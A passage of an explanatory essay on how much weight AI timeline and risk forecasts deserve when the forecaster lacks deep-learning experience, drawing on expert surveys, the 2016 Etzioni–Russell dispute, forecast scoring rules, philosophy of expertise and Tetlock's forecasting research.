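# How much weight AI forecasts deserve when the forecaster has no deep-learning credentials

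## Which forecasts and which experts are in question?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and how they will affect the economy and human safety. Governments, companies and charities use these estimates to plan. Some forecasters build AI systems for a living. Many others are philosophers, economists, safety researchers or generalist forecasters who have never built one. When the two groups disagree, readers have to decide how much the missing experience matters.

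The experience in question is mostly with deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a stack of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value to the next layer. Engineers start with random weights, feed the network examples, measure how far its outputs miss the target, and use calculus to work out how to adjust each weight to reduce the error slightly. They often repeat this millions of times. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns in this way to predict the next fragment of a text. Before deep learning took over in the 2010s, most AI researchers wrote logical rules and search procedures or built statistical models whose parts they had chosen themselves, so someone can have had a long and distinguished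 career in AI without working on deep learning.

### Four kinds of forecast

The narrowest AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The pooled answers gave at least an even chance that within ten years an AI system could beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after only twenty minutes of play. Anyone with the games could check this forecast by comparing a system's scores with those of novices.

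A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, taken together, put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasts of economic effects concern what happens once people use the technology. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Forecasts of catastrophic risk give the probability of a disaster. Between 38% and 51% of Grace and colleagues' respondents, depending on how the question was phrased, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

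Even specialists can mistake one kind of forecast for another, and newspaper readers are more likely to. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, as opposed to every task, better and more cheaply than people. The pooled date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, usefully separates technical capability from deployment and both from the transformation of society, but it treats the 2116 forecast as one that requires deployment. Grace and colleagues had told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions, and they say they do not know what produced the gap.

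The meaning of "expert" shifts in the same way. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took it as a warning from the scientists who had built the technology. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the range of relevant experts should be wider, because the public debate over whether AI will transform society is mostly about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technologies tend to follow over the long run. They note that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to start the deep-learning boom, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament. They grant that the public has reason to defer on technical questions, such as those about computing resources or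 how far present methods can scale up. Their argument is conceptual and relies on stylised camps, and they offer no evidence that a historian of technology would forecast any better than an engineer.

### Practitioners and outsiders

A practitioner is someone with recent research or engineering experience in deep learning. An outsider is someone who forecasts AI without that experience, however much they know about other subjects. Credentials such as degrees, citations or a post at a laboratory are public signs of expertise, but they match this distinction only loosely, as some of the people below show.

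AI researchers from older traditions are the outsiders who most resemble deep-learning experts. Douglas Lenat spent most of his career on Cyc, an attempt to write common-sense knowledge by hand in a form a computer could reason with. Stuart Russell is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute lists him as a professor of computer science at Berkeley and a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American learned society. His early research was in logic and probabilistic reasoning, but he has since co-authored deep-learning papers with his students.

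Another group is safety researchers with no research record in machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote mainly about decision theory and the behaviour of goal-seeking agents. Daniel Kokotajlo was a graduate student in philosophy before he worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. His OpenAI post is a credential and no doubt gave him a close view of the lab's work, but his job was not to train neural networks.

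The philosophers reached opposite forecasts despite their shared profession. Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to alert general readers to the dangers of advanced AI. Hubert Dreyfus, at Berkeley, argued for decades that computers without bodies would never come near human intelligence.

Economists and other scholars form a looser group. Acemoglu, at MIT, clearly belongs in it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he changed fields, so there is some case for grouping him with Lenat. Allan Dafoe, discussed below, is a political scientist.

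The last group is generalists with tested records. Superforecasters are people whom organisers selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run questions about politics and economics. Warren Hatch came to forecasting from finance, qualified as a superforecaster and went on to run the forecasting company Good Judgment. Eli Lifland is best known for his high rankings in forecasting competitions. He also co-wrote a 2020 paper on software for attacking language-processing networks, though readers often take him for a pure generalist. Whether the paper makes him a practitioner depends on how recent a practitioner's work must be.

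### Doing the work and talking about it

Someone who has never trained a neural network may still have spent ten years talking with people who do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work as its members do without being able to do it. According to the Physics World review *Spot the physicist*, they rank interactional expertise above what an outsider can learn from popular books or even from the original research papers, because researchers in a field have a good deal of know-how that nobody writes down.

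The idea grew out of a dispute about AI. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, recall that Dreyfus thought machines would need bodies to be intelligent, and that Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described as completely fluent in speech. Collins agreed with Lenat on that point but doubted that anyone could socialise a computer. He concluded more generally that a community needs both practice and language to build up its understanding, but an individual can acquire that understanding through the language alone. In the boldest version of this claim, no language-only test could distinguish a person with full interactional expertise from a contributor. Collins and Evans call this a conjecture, say they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people, and now think it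 needs some modification.

In their test, the imitation game, a judge questions an expert and someone with only interactional expertise, and tries to tell which is which. *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (Mind Hacks, 2008) describes an early experiment in which judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from colour-sighted ones by talking to them about colour. A reviewer in American Scientist found these experiments strange, since seeing colours is an ordinary human capacity and hardly an expertise. That complaint seems fair, so the evidence has to come mainly from the gravitational-wave tests.

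Collins had spent years among the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, but he could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a specialist, and nine other specialists read the paired answers. Seven of the nine could not tell which answers were his, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

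Collins repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions, more kinds of people and a maximum score of 32. Specialist markers gave the gravitational-wave physicists an average of 27 and Collins 25. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department got 19, and two social scientists who knew his work got 17. Social scientists without that background gave every group between 17 and 20, so their marks barely separated the experts from the others.

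The tests have limits. The organisers barred mathematical questions, and in the first test they edited out stylistic giveaways. The Physics World reviewer argues that a physicist from another specialism would still referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who is fluent in the field's language, because doing physics teaches general skills that talking about it does not. The 2015 scores are some evidence against this, since the neighbouring physicists did much worse than Collins. But refereeing may well involve checking the mathematics, which the rules excluded, and the comparison involves only a handful of people in an exercise that Collins both designed and took part in.

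Collins's account of how his expertise decayed is more telling for outsiders who forecast AI. By 2015 he was attending about one meeting a year. On one question he was sure the physicists were wrong, but after many enquiries he found that his answer had been right a decade earlier and that physicists had since changed their minds. Of the 45 physicists who sent emails in the first two days after a possible detection, he roughly knew 20, where a few years before he would have known perhaps 40, so he often could not tell how seriously to take a message. Fluency would presumably fade faster in deep learning, where methods turn over within a few years. Also, none of the eight questions asked for a dated prediction, so a high mark was evidence that Collins understood the physics of the day, but not that he, or even the physicists, could have said when the first detection would come.

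### Scoring a forecast

We can test how well someone forecasts by recording their probabilities and comparing them with what happens. One measure is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Calibration alone does not show how useful a forecaster is. Suppose forecaster A gives a 50% chance to each of ten events, and five happen. Forecaster B gives 80% to five of the same events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is more useful because B separated the likely events from the unlikely ones.

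The Brier score captures the difference. For each event, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's score is the average penalty, and lower is better. A's error is 0.5 whichever way each event goes, so A scores 0.5² = 0.25. B leaned the right way on eight events, for a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 each, and the wrong way on two, for a penalty of 0.8² = 0.64 each. B's score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

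The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, A averages −0.69 and B about −0.50, so B does better under both rules. Under both, a forecaster who truly believes 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%. The rules differ most over confident mistakes, so the choice between them matters a good deal for rare disasters. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would get a log score of minus infinity.

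Ten events are too few to prove anything. If B's first five events had been coin tosses, at least four would have come up about 19% of the time. Comparing people's scores is also fair only when they forecast the same questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones. Few AI forecasts have resolved, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses. Benchmark forecasts can be scored within months or a few years, but nobody can yet score a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction.

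### The dispute over Etzioni's survey

Without scores, people often ask experts instead. An argument in 2016 was about how much the answer depends on which experts one asks and how one words the question.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the earlier survey, which the two philosophers sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI more loosely than Grace and colleagues later did, as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked by what year HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, and how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be.

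| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
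| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The bottom row is the one that was widely repeated. About two-thirds of the replies behind it came from the conference groups, whose members had attended events that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors gave "extremely bad" less than half the probability that the pooled sample did. Some sceptics did not take part. Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and allowed Müller and Bostrom to print his refusal. They followed up with 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to rule out a skew.

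These experts were also not experts on deep learning in particular. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, only 39.6% picked neural networks, fewer than picked cognitive science, though they could choose as many approaches as they liked. The list of most-cited authors counted citations from all years, which favours people who became known before deep learning took off. Many of the "top 100" may well have been outsiders by the standard of recent deep-learning experience.

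Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a rank given for significant contributions, usually sustained over ten years or more. The question, preserved in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with the headline that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

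Russell was one of the 80, and because he had ticked "more than 25 years", he was counted among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. He had then treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred a lack of concern. They noted that he could have used the same figures to run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom also states explicitly in his book that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near.

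Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. Etzioni's options also left no room for probabilities, so a fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would naturally have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2300. His result fits well with the earlier survey, in which the most-cited authors gave even odds of HLMI by 2050 and only a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that a longer analysis by Dafoe and Russell found the two sets of results similar, though it was Bostrom's institute and Dafoe was a research associate there.

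Dafoe and Russell also chose how to present the results. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. That could mean as few as 15 of 29 people, and the 15% combines two answer options, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". Only "extremely bad" mentioned existential catastrophe, and the same group gave it an average probability of 8%. Credentials could not have settled the dispute, because there was a senior AI researcher on each side.

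Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left the remaining differences to be settled over time. Inverse quotes him as calling malevolent AI reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, and Dafoe and Russell had not claimed that it would come any sooner. The two sides disagreed about whether a danger that most experts place more than 25 years away deserves attention now, and neither survey included that question.

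## How can a non-expert decide whom to believe?

Few readers of the exchange between Etzioni and his critics could check the technical claims for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats this as a general problem. A novice hears two self-described experts contradict each other, and she doesn't trust her own opinions on the subject enough to choose between them. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that laypeople who rely on experts necessarily do so blindly. Goldman is a little more hopeful, because a novice can have good reason to think that one expert has better grounds than the other without knowing what those grounds are.

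The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and the skill to find true answers to new questions about it. In a weaker sense, he says, an expert is someone who knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it, even if that person's own conclusions are mostly wrong. Many outsiders who write about AI are probably experts in the weaker sense. But a forecast answers a new question, so people who want one need an expert in the stronger sense.

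Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including the credentials they award), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Suppose a practitioner who trains language models at a large company gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2035, while a philosopher who has written about AI for ten years thinks the chance won't reach 50% until 2080. How much would each source help a novice decide whom to believe?

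### Arguments, credentials and motives

A novice will find it hard to decide whom to believe from the arguments themselves. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can tell too. If the practitioner claims that a new training method will soon let models work unaided for weeks, the novice can't judge whether the claim is true or how strongly it supports the 2035 forecast. The philosopher might reply that earlier researchers also expected human-level AI within a generation. The novice can look that up, but she still has to decide how much it matters.

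As a fallback, Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If the practitioner answers each of the philosopher's points and the philosopher leaves the practitioner's points unanswered, that is some sign that the practitioner knows more. He puts less trust in quick, polished replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Here, even unanswered points are a doubtful sign. Philosophers argue for a living, while an engineer may never have had to defend a predicted date in public, so the philosopher could easily win the debate and still know less.

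Credentials are easier to check. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement among experts, because examiners pass trainees who have mastered the field's methods and accept what its experts regard as basic facts. Their doctorates are therefore decent evidence that the practitioner understands machine learning and that the philosopher can analyse an argument. But their examiners didn't test whether they could predict when a future technology would arrive. The closest credential for that is the superforecaster label, which people earn mostly by forecasting well on short-run questions about other subjects.

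Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs as evidence that motives matter. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Our practitioner may own shares whose price depends on investors expecting powerful AI soon, and the philosopher may have a sceptical book to sell. Goldman notes that such interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out about an expert, but they only help her choose when one side clearly has more to gain.

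A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. If deep-learning researchers do this, consulting more of them will not reveal it.

### When more believers add evidence

Goldman objects to deciding whom to believe by counting how many experts agree with the practitioner and how many with the philosopher. He uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to argue that a guru with a thousand slavish followers is no more credible than the guru alone.

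Let H be the claim that HLMI will arrive by 2050, and suppose the novice learns that an expert, X, believes H. She should multiply her odds on H by this ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If she then learns that a second expert, Y, also believes H, she should multiply again by:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

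If Y follows X blindly, Y will believe H whenever X does, whether H is true or false. Both probabilities in the second ratio are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, but does so equally often whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Suppose X would believe a claim H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A novice who is 50% confident in H should move to 80% on learning that X believes it. If Y is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, she should then move to about 94%. If Y is a non-discriminating reflector, who would agree with X whether or not H were true, she should stay at 80%.

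A small group of independent thinkers can deserve more weight than a large group who follow one another. Goldman says he would not favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices should assume independence unless they have evidence against it. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. This is a reasonable worry about AI surveys, because many of the conference-goers who dominated Müller and Bostrom's sample may have read the same books and heard the same talks.

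The main reply to Goldman is David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006). Coady agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way for a novice to decide, but he thinks it is sometimes justified. He denies that opinions that depend on other people's are always worthless. In his view, Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption, and the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

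Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her case with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the opposite answer, but Chad has copied Beth. If Chad first checked that Beth was good at logic, his copying is evidence that she is, which gives her answer some support. If he copied blindly, Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing, but she thinks this is because he was irrational, so she sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

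Lackey's point about careful copying seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, and it is compatible with Goldman's formula.

A follower who picks leaders with care is more likely to be following X when X is right, which puts the second ratio above 1. Suppose the novice thinks X is equally likely to be a good judge, with the 80% and 20% rates above, or no better than a coin toss. X's opinion alone moves her from 50% to 65%. If X also has a follower who would copy a good judge 90% of the time and a useless one 30% of the time, the novice should move to 72.5%. More followers of this kind would take her closer to 80% but never past it, because their agreement is evidence only that X is a good judge.

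Barnett thinks dependence between people's opinions matters even when everyone is rational and nobody copies. He imagines that Dawn sexes chickens by their head movements and millions of other people do it by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies either. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the others say it is male, an onlooker should think it about 50% likely that the chicken is female, because the millions using the same method were bound to agree with one another. Similarly, if a thousand practitioners extend the same graph of past progress, their agreement is mainly evidence of what the graph shows.

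### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that a novice who can't answer a field's questions can still check some of an expert's past answers, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, for example, ordinary people could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone repeatedly predicts such things correctly, a novice can infer that this person knows something she doesn't. She can then extend some trust to people whom that expert trains or recommends.

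Neither the practitioner nor the philosopher can have a record on HLMI, which has not arrived. They may have records on nearer questions, such as benchmark scores, but the novice would have to judge how much success at forecasting one year ahead counts for a forecast of ten or fifty. She may also find that neither of them wrote down any probabilities. Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally know the experts' records. He also extends credit from proven experts to the people they trained, but this helps little here, because the practitioner's teachers proved that they could build working systems, not that they could predict when others would build better ones.

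### Trespassing

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effect. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as his leading example of someone who is competent in one field and passes judgment in another where he is not. By Ballantyne's definition, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well, but can still be wrong, as Newton was about some of physics.

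Experts who make forecasts outside their own field can lack the relevant evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. A statistician might have the skill to interpret benchmark results but not have looked at them. Someone else might have read every paper and still be unable to tell a sound experiment from a flawed one. A philosopher who forecasts benchmark scores without having seen past results, and who could not judge an experiment, lacks both evidence and skill.

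Ballantyne gives two explanations for why trespassers don't notice that they are trespassing. The first comes from Socrates, who thought that the craftsmen of Athens believed themselves wise about everything else because they were so good at their own work. The second is the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to be poor at recognising how little they know, because they would need the same knowledge to see their mistakes. But that effect applies to any novice, whether or not she is an expert elsewhere. Ballantyne relies more on examples such as Pauling than on measurements to support the claim that success in one field makes people especially overconfident in another.

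Ballantyne has better evidence that skills often fail to transfer. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle failed to solve another with the same structure when the subject switched between medicine and warfare. Skills can transfer between closely related fields, though. In a 1991 study, high-school students and professional historians used fragmentary, conflicting documents to explain events at the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the students. By analogy, we might expect an AI researcher from an older tradition to adapt to deep learning better than a philosopher would, though Ballantyne did not test this.

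### Who trespasses on an AI forecast?

Many questions draw on several fields. Ballantyne calls them hybridized questions and gives the example of what killed the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in only one of these fields who answers confidently is probably making judgments outside their expertise.

A machine-learning researcher who forecasts unemployment may know what the next models will do, but job losses also depend on how fast firms adopt them, how much more customers buy as prices fall, and what other work people can find. She might reply that economics is no help in predicting the effects of a technology this new. Ballantyne allows that defence in principle, but the researcher would need good reason to believe it, and she will struggle to find one if she hasn't studied economics.

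A philosopher who forecasts model capabilities is working outside his field. He will probably say that his training in spotting bad arguments carries over. Ballantyne replies that critical thinking depends heavily on background knowledge, and that without a track record in the new field, the philosopher can't know whether his skills have transferred. Economists who forecast AI's effects also have to make judgments outside their field. Acemoglu, for example, needed some view of which tasks AI can do to estimate its effect on productivity.

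Ballantyne recommends that people who make judgments outside their field either acquire the missing expertise or stop giving confident answers. They can also make a conditional claim within their own field. A machine-learning researcher could say that models will be able to do most bookkeeping by a certain year, and leave it to economists to predict what happens to bookkeepers. Or they can work with someone from the other field who checks their conclusions.

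When HLMI will arrive is even more of a hybrid question. Answering it takes knowledge of deep learning, chip supply, investment and what people do in their jobs, as well as skill at forecasting. The practitioner in our example is an expert on an important part of this, and the philosopher perhaps on none of it, which is some reason to lean towards the practitioner. But Ballantyne's argument gives both of them reason to be less confident, especially if their forecasts are narrow. A philosopher who spreads his probability over the whole century claims much less than an engineer who is 95% sure that HLMI will arrive in the next five years.

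Some writers think Ballantyne's standard is too strict. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that a trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer before trespassing is justified. By deference they mean taking other people's opinions, and the shape of the existing debate, very seriously. An outsider could meet this condition and still disagree with most practitioners, provided he understood why they held their view.

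In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Smith describes Ballantyne's essay as basically an argument that people should stay in their intellectual lane. That is a little unfair, since Ballantyne encourages people to investigate other fields and suspects that we must trespass to answer most important questions. But Smith's question is a good one for AI. If deep-learning researchers claim the whole future of AI as their subject, economists discussing the labour market become trespassers.

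### Is long-range AI forecasting a cognitive island?

Goldman's and Ballantyne's advice is of little use if outsiders have no way to recognise an expert. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if only its own experts can evaluate its experts. This happens when outsiders have no test of expertise whose results they can understand, and the field has no links to another field that has one. Car repair is not an island, because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Particle physics has no such test, but it isn't an island either, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are plausible islands.

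Long-range AI forecasting does not meet the first condition, at least in principle. Nguyen points out that nobody can yet verify "It's going to rain tomorrow," but that this doesn't make the statement esoteric. The same is true of a forecast that machines will outperform people at every task by 2050. But this doesn't help much if someone has to decide now whether to believe the practitioner or the philosopher.

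The success of related fields helps a non-expert judge AI forecasts only a little. Anyone can see that chatbots work, which is good reason to trust deep-learning engineers about how to build them. Engineers also have to predict roughly how a model will perform before spending heavily to train it, so their successes lend some support to their short-range forecasts. But they can build this year's model without knowing when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, so a working chatbot is weak evidence for anyone's forecast about 2050.

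Nguyen calls such intermediate cases cognitive swamps. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which was not a true island but was so hard for outsiders to check that it worked like one for a time. Long-range AI timelines also look like a swamp. Forecasts of catastrophic risk are closer to an island, because if no catastrophe happens, the person who gave it a 10% chance and the person who gave it 1% can both say they were right.

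Nguyen thinks people on an island still have some ability to recognise experts, because most of them are not complete novices. He imagines a student whose adviser keeps raising arguments that she recognises, after some thought, as better than her own. She can reasonably conclude that the adviser knows more than she does. Someone who has learned a moderate amount about deep learning could judge practitioners and philosophers in the same way.

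People with mistaken views may choose advisers who share the mistake, then grow more confident because their advisers agree with them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Someone convinced that larger models will soon do everything will tend to find optimistic engineers perceptive, and someone who thinks intelligence needs a body will probably feel the same about followers of Dreyfus. These two trust different experts, so they can't settle their disagreement by appealing to experts. They could still agree to score both camps' predictions against next year's benchmark results, which they could read without knowing how to train a neural network.

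## Does knowing a subject make people better at forecasting it?

Few AI forecasts can be scored yet, but researchers have scored enough predictions in politics, medicine, social science and energy to see whether specialists do better than other people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study. He spent almost twenty years collecting experts' predictions about political and economic events and scoring them against the outcomes, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

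### Specialists, dilettantes and students

Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to the 2014 article *Forecasting tournaments*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, according to Jason Collins's blog review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Most questions offered three possible outcomes. For example, an expert might divide ten points among three ranges for a country's economic growth, based on how likely each seemed: below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock compared the answers with a baseline that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. The experts did only slightly better than the baseline.

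Tetlock also had experts forecast events outside their own specialism, and he called them dilettantes when they did so. They did about as well as the specialists, according to Steve LeCompte's review of the book. Both groups overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and the specialists did so more than the dilettantes.

The dilettantes in this study had PhDs and were forecasting outside their precise area. Many people remember the result as a victory for well-read amateurs. Gavin Leech, who reviewed the evidence with Misha Yagudin in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), had remembered it that way too until he went back to the book. The study's closest equivalent to amateurs was a group of psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who did worse than the chimp and far worse than the experts.

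Simple statistical rules did better than any of these groups. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did slightly worse than rules that always predicted more of the same. More complex statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin.

Knowledge of politics therefore seems to have helped a good deal up to some point between the students' level and the dilettantes', and very little after that. An AI forecaster who trained in another branch of computer science is probably more like the dilettantes, and someone who has read a few newspaper articles about chatbots is more like the students.

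How the experts thought mattered more than what they specialised in. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels for two styles of thinking. Hedgehogs explain everything with one big idea, while foxes combine many small ones and doubt grand theories. The foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialism, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

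Some hedgehogs said they had nearly been right, or that it was safer to err in the direction they had chosen. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such claims, but no plausible adjustment closed the gap. When the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in 2011, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that the book and a later symposium had already covered each of his arguments.

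Open-mindedness also had a drawback. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, and then asked about detailed routes to each outcome, involving separatist election wins, referendum results and economic downturns. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes. LeCompte reports that such exercises inflated the specialists' estimates more than the dilettantes'. Someone who knows a subject well can imagine many ways for it to change, and each starts to look likely with enough detail.

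### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it made experts look worse than they are. In *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he noted that one of Tetlock's rules for choosing questions was that they pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan argued that experts find a question dumb when their whole field already agrees on the answer, so Tetlock had tested them only where they disagreed with one another. He accepted that experts make overconfident predictions about controversial matters, but denied that this showed anything about their core findings.

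Caplan later added, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, that the questions were too easy for the chimp because Tetlock had already divided the possible answers into three sensible ranges. A chimp choosing from all possible growth rates might have picked a million per cent, a mistake no economist would have made. Caplan also complained that Tetlock said too little about the undergraduates, whose scores were the best evidence in the book that experts know something.

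In a later paper, Tetlock and his co-authors agree that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done, and write that the book never showed that the experts did no better than dart-throwing chimps. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said the major finding was overconfidence. But he still defends using questions of middling difficulty, because easy ones would let almost anybody look skilled. For example, it was easy to see in the 1990s that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to test a nuclear weapon.

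Caplan seems right about the chimp, whose score depends heavily on which questions Tetlock asked and how he divided the answers. His objection is weaker against the comparison between specialists and dilettantes, since both groups faced the same sort of questions. It still has some force, because specialists might have done better on questions that their own field had settled and other fields had not. Under Caplan's post, Robin Hanson, the economist who had once worked on AI, called this a fine hypothesis and said he hoped someone would test it. Until someone does, the safest reading is that specialists had no clear advantage on questions that divided their own field, as the arrival date of HLMI does.

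### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock had also collected longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, the last of which nobody could score until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared specialists with well-educated generalists at predicting which countries would openly declare and test nuclear weapons, and which national borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Participants gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

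The groups were small. In 1988 there were 13 participants, 4 of whom counted as experts on nuclear weapons. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 nuclear experts and 9 border experts, and one person could be both. Tetlock and colleagues had no test of knowledge, so they relied on participants' own accounts of their careers and publications. Participants spent only about a minute on each country.

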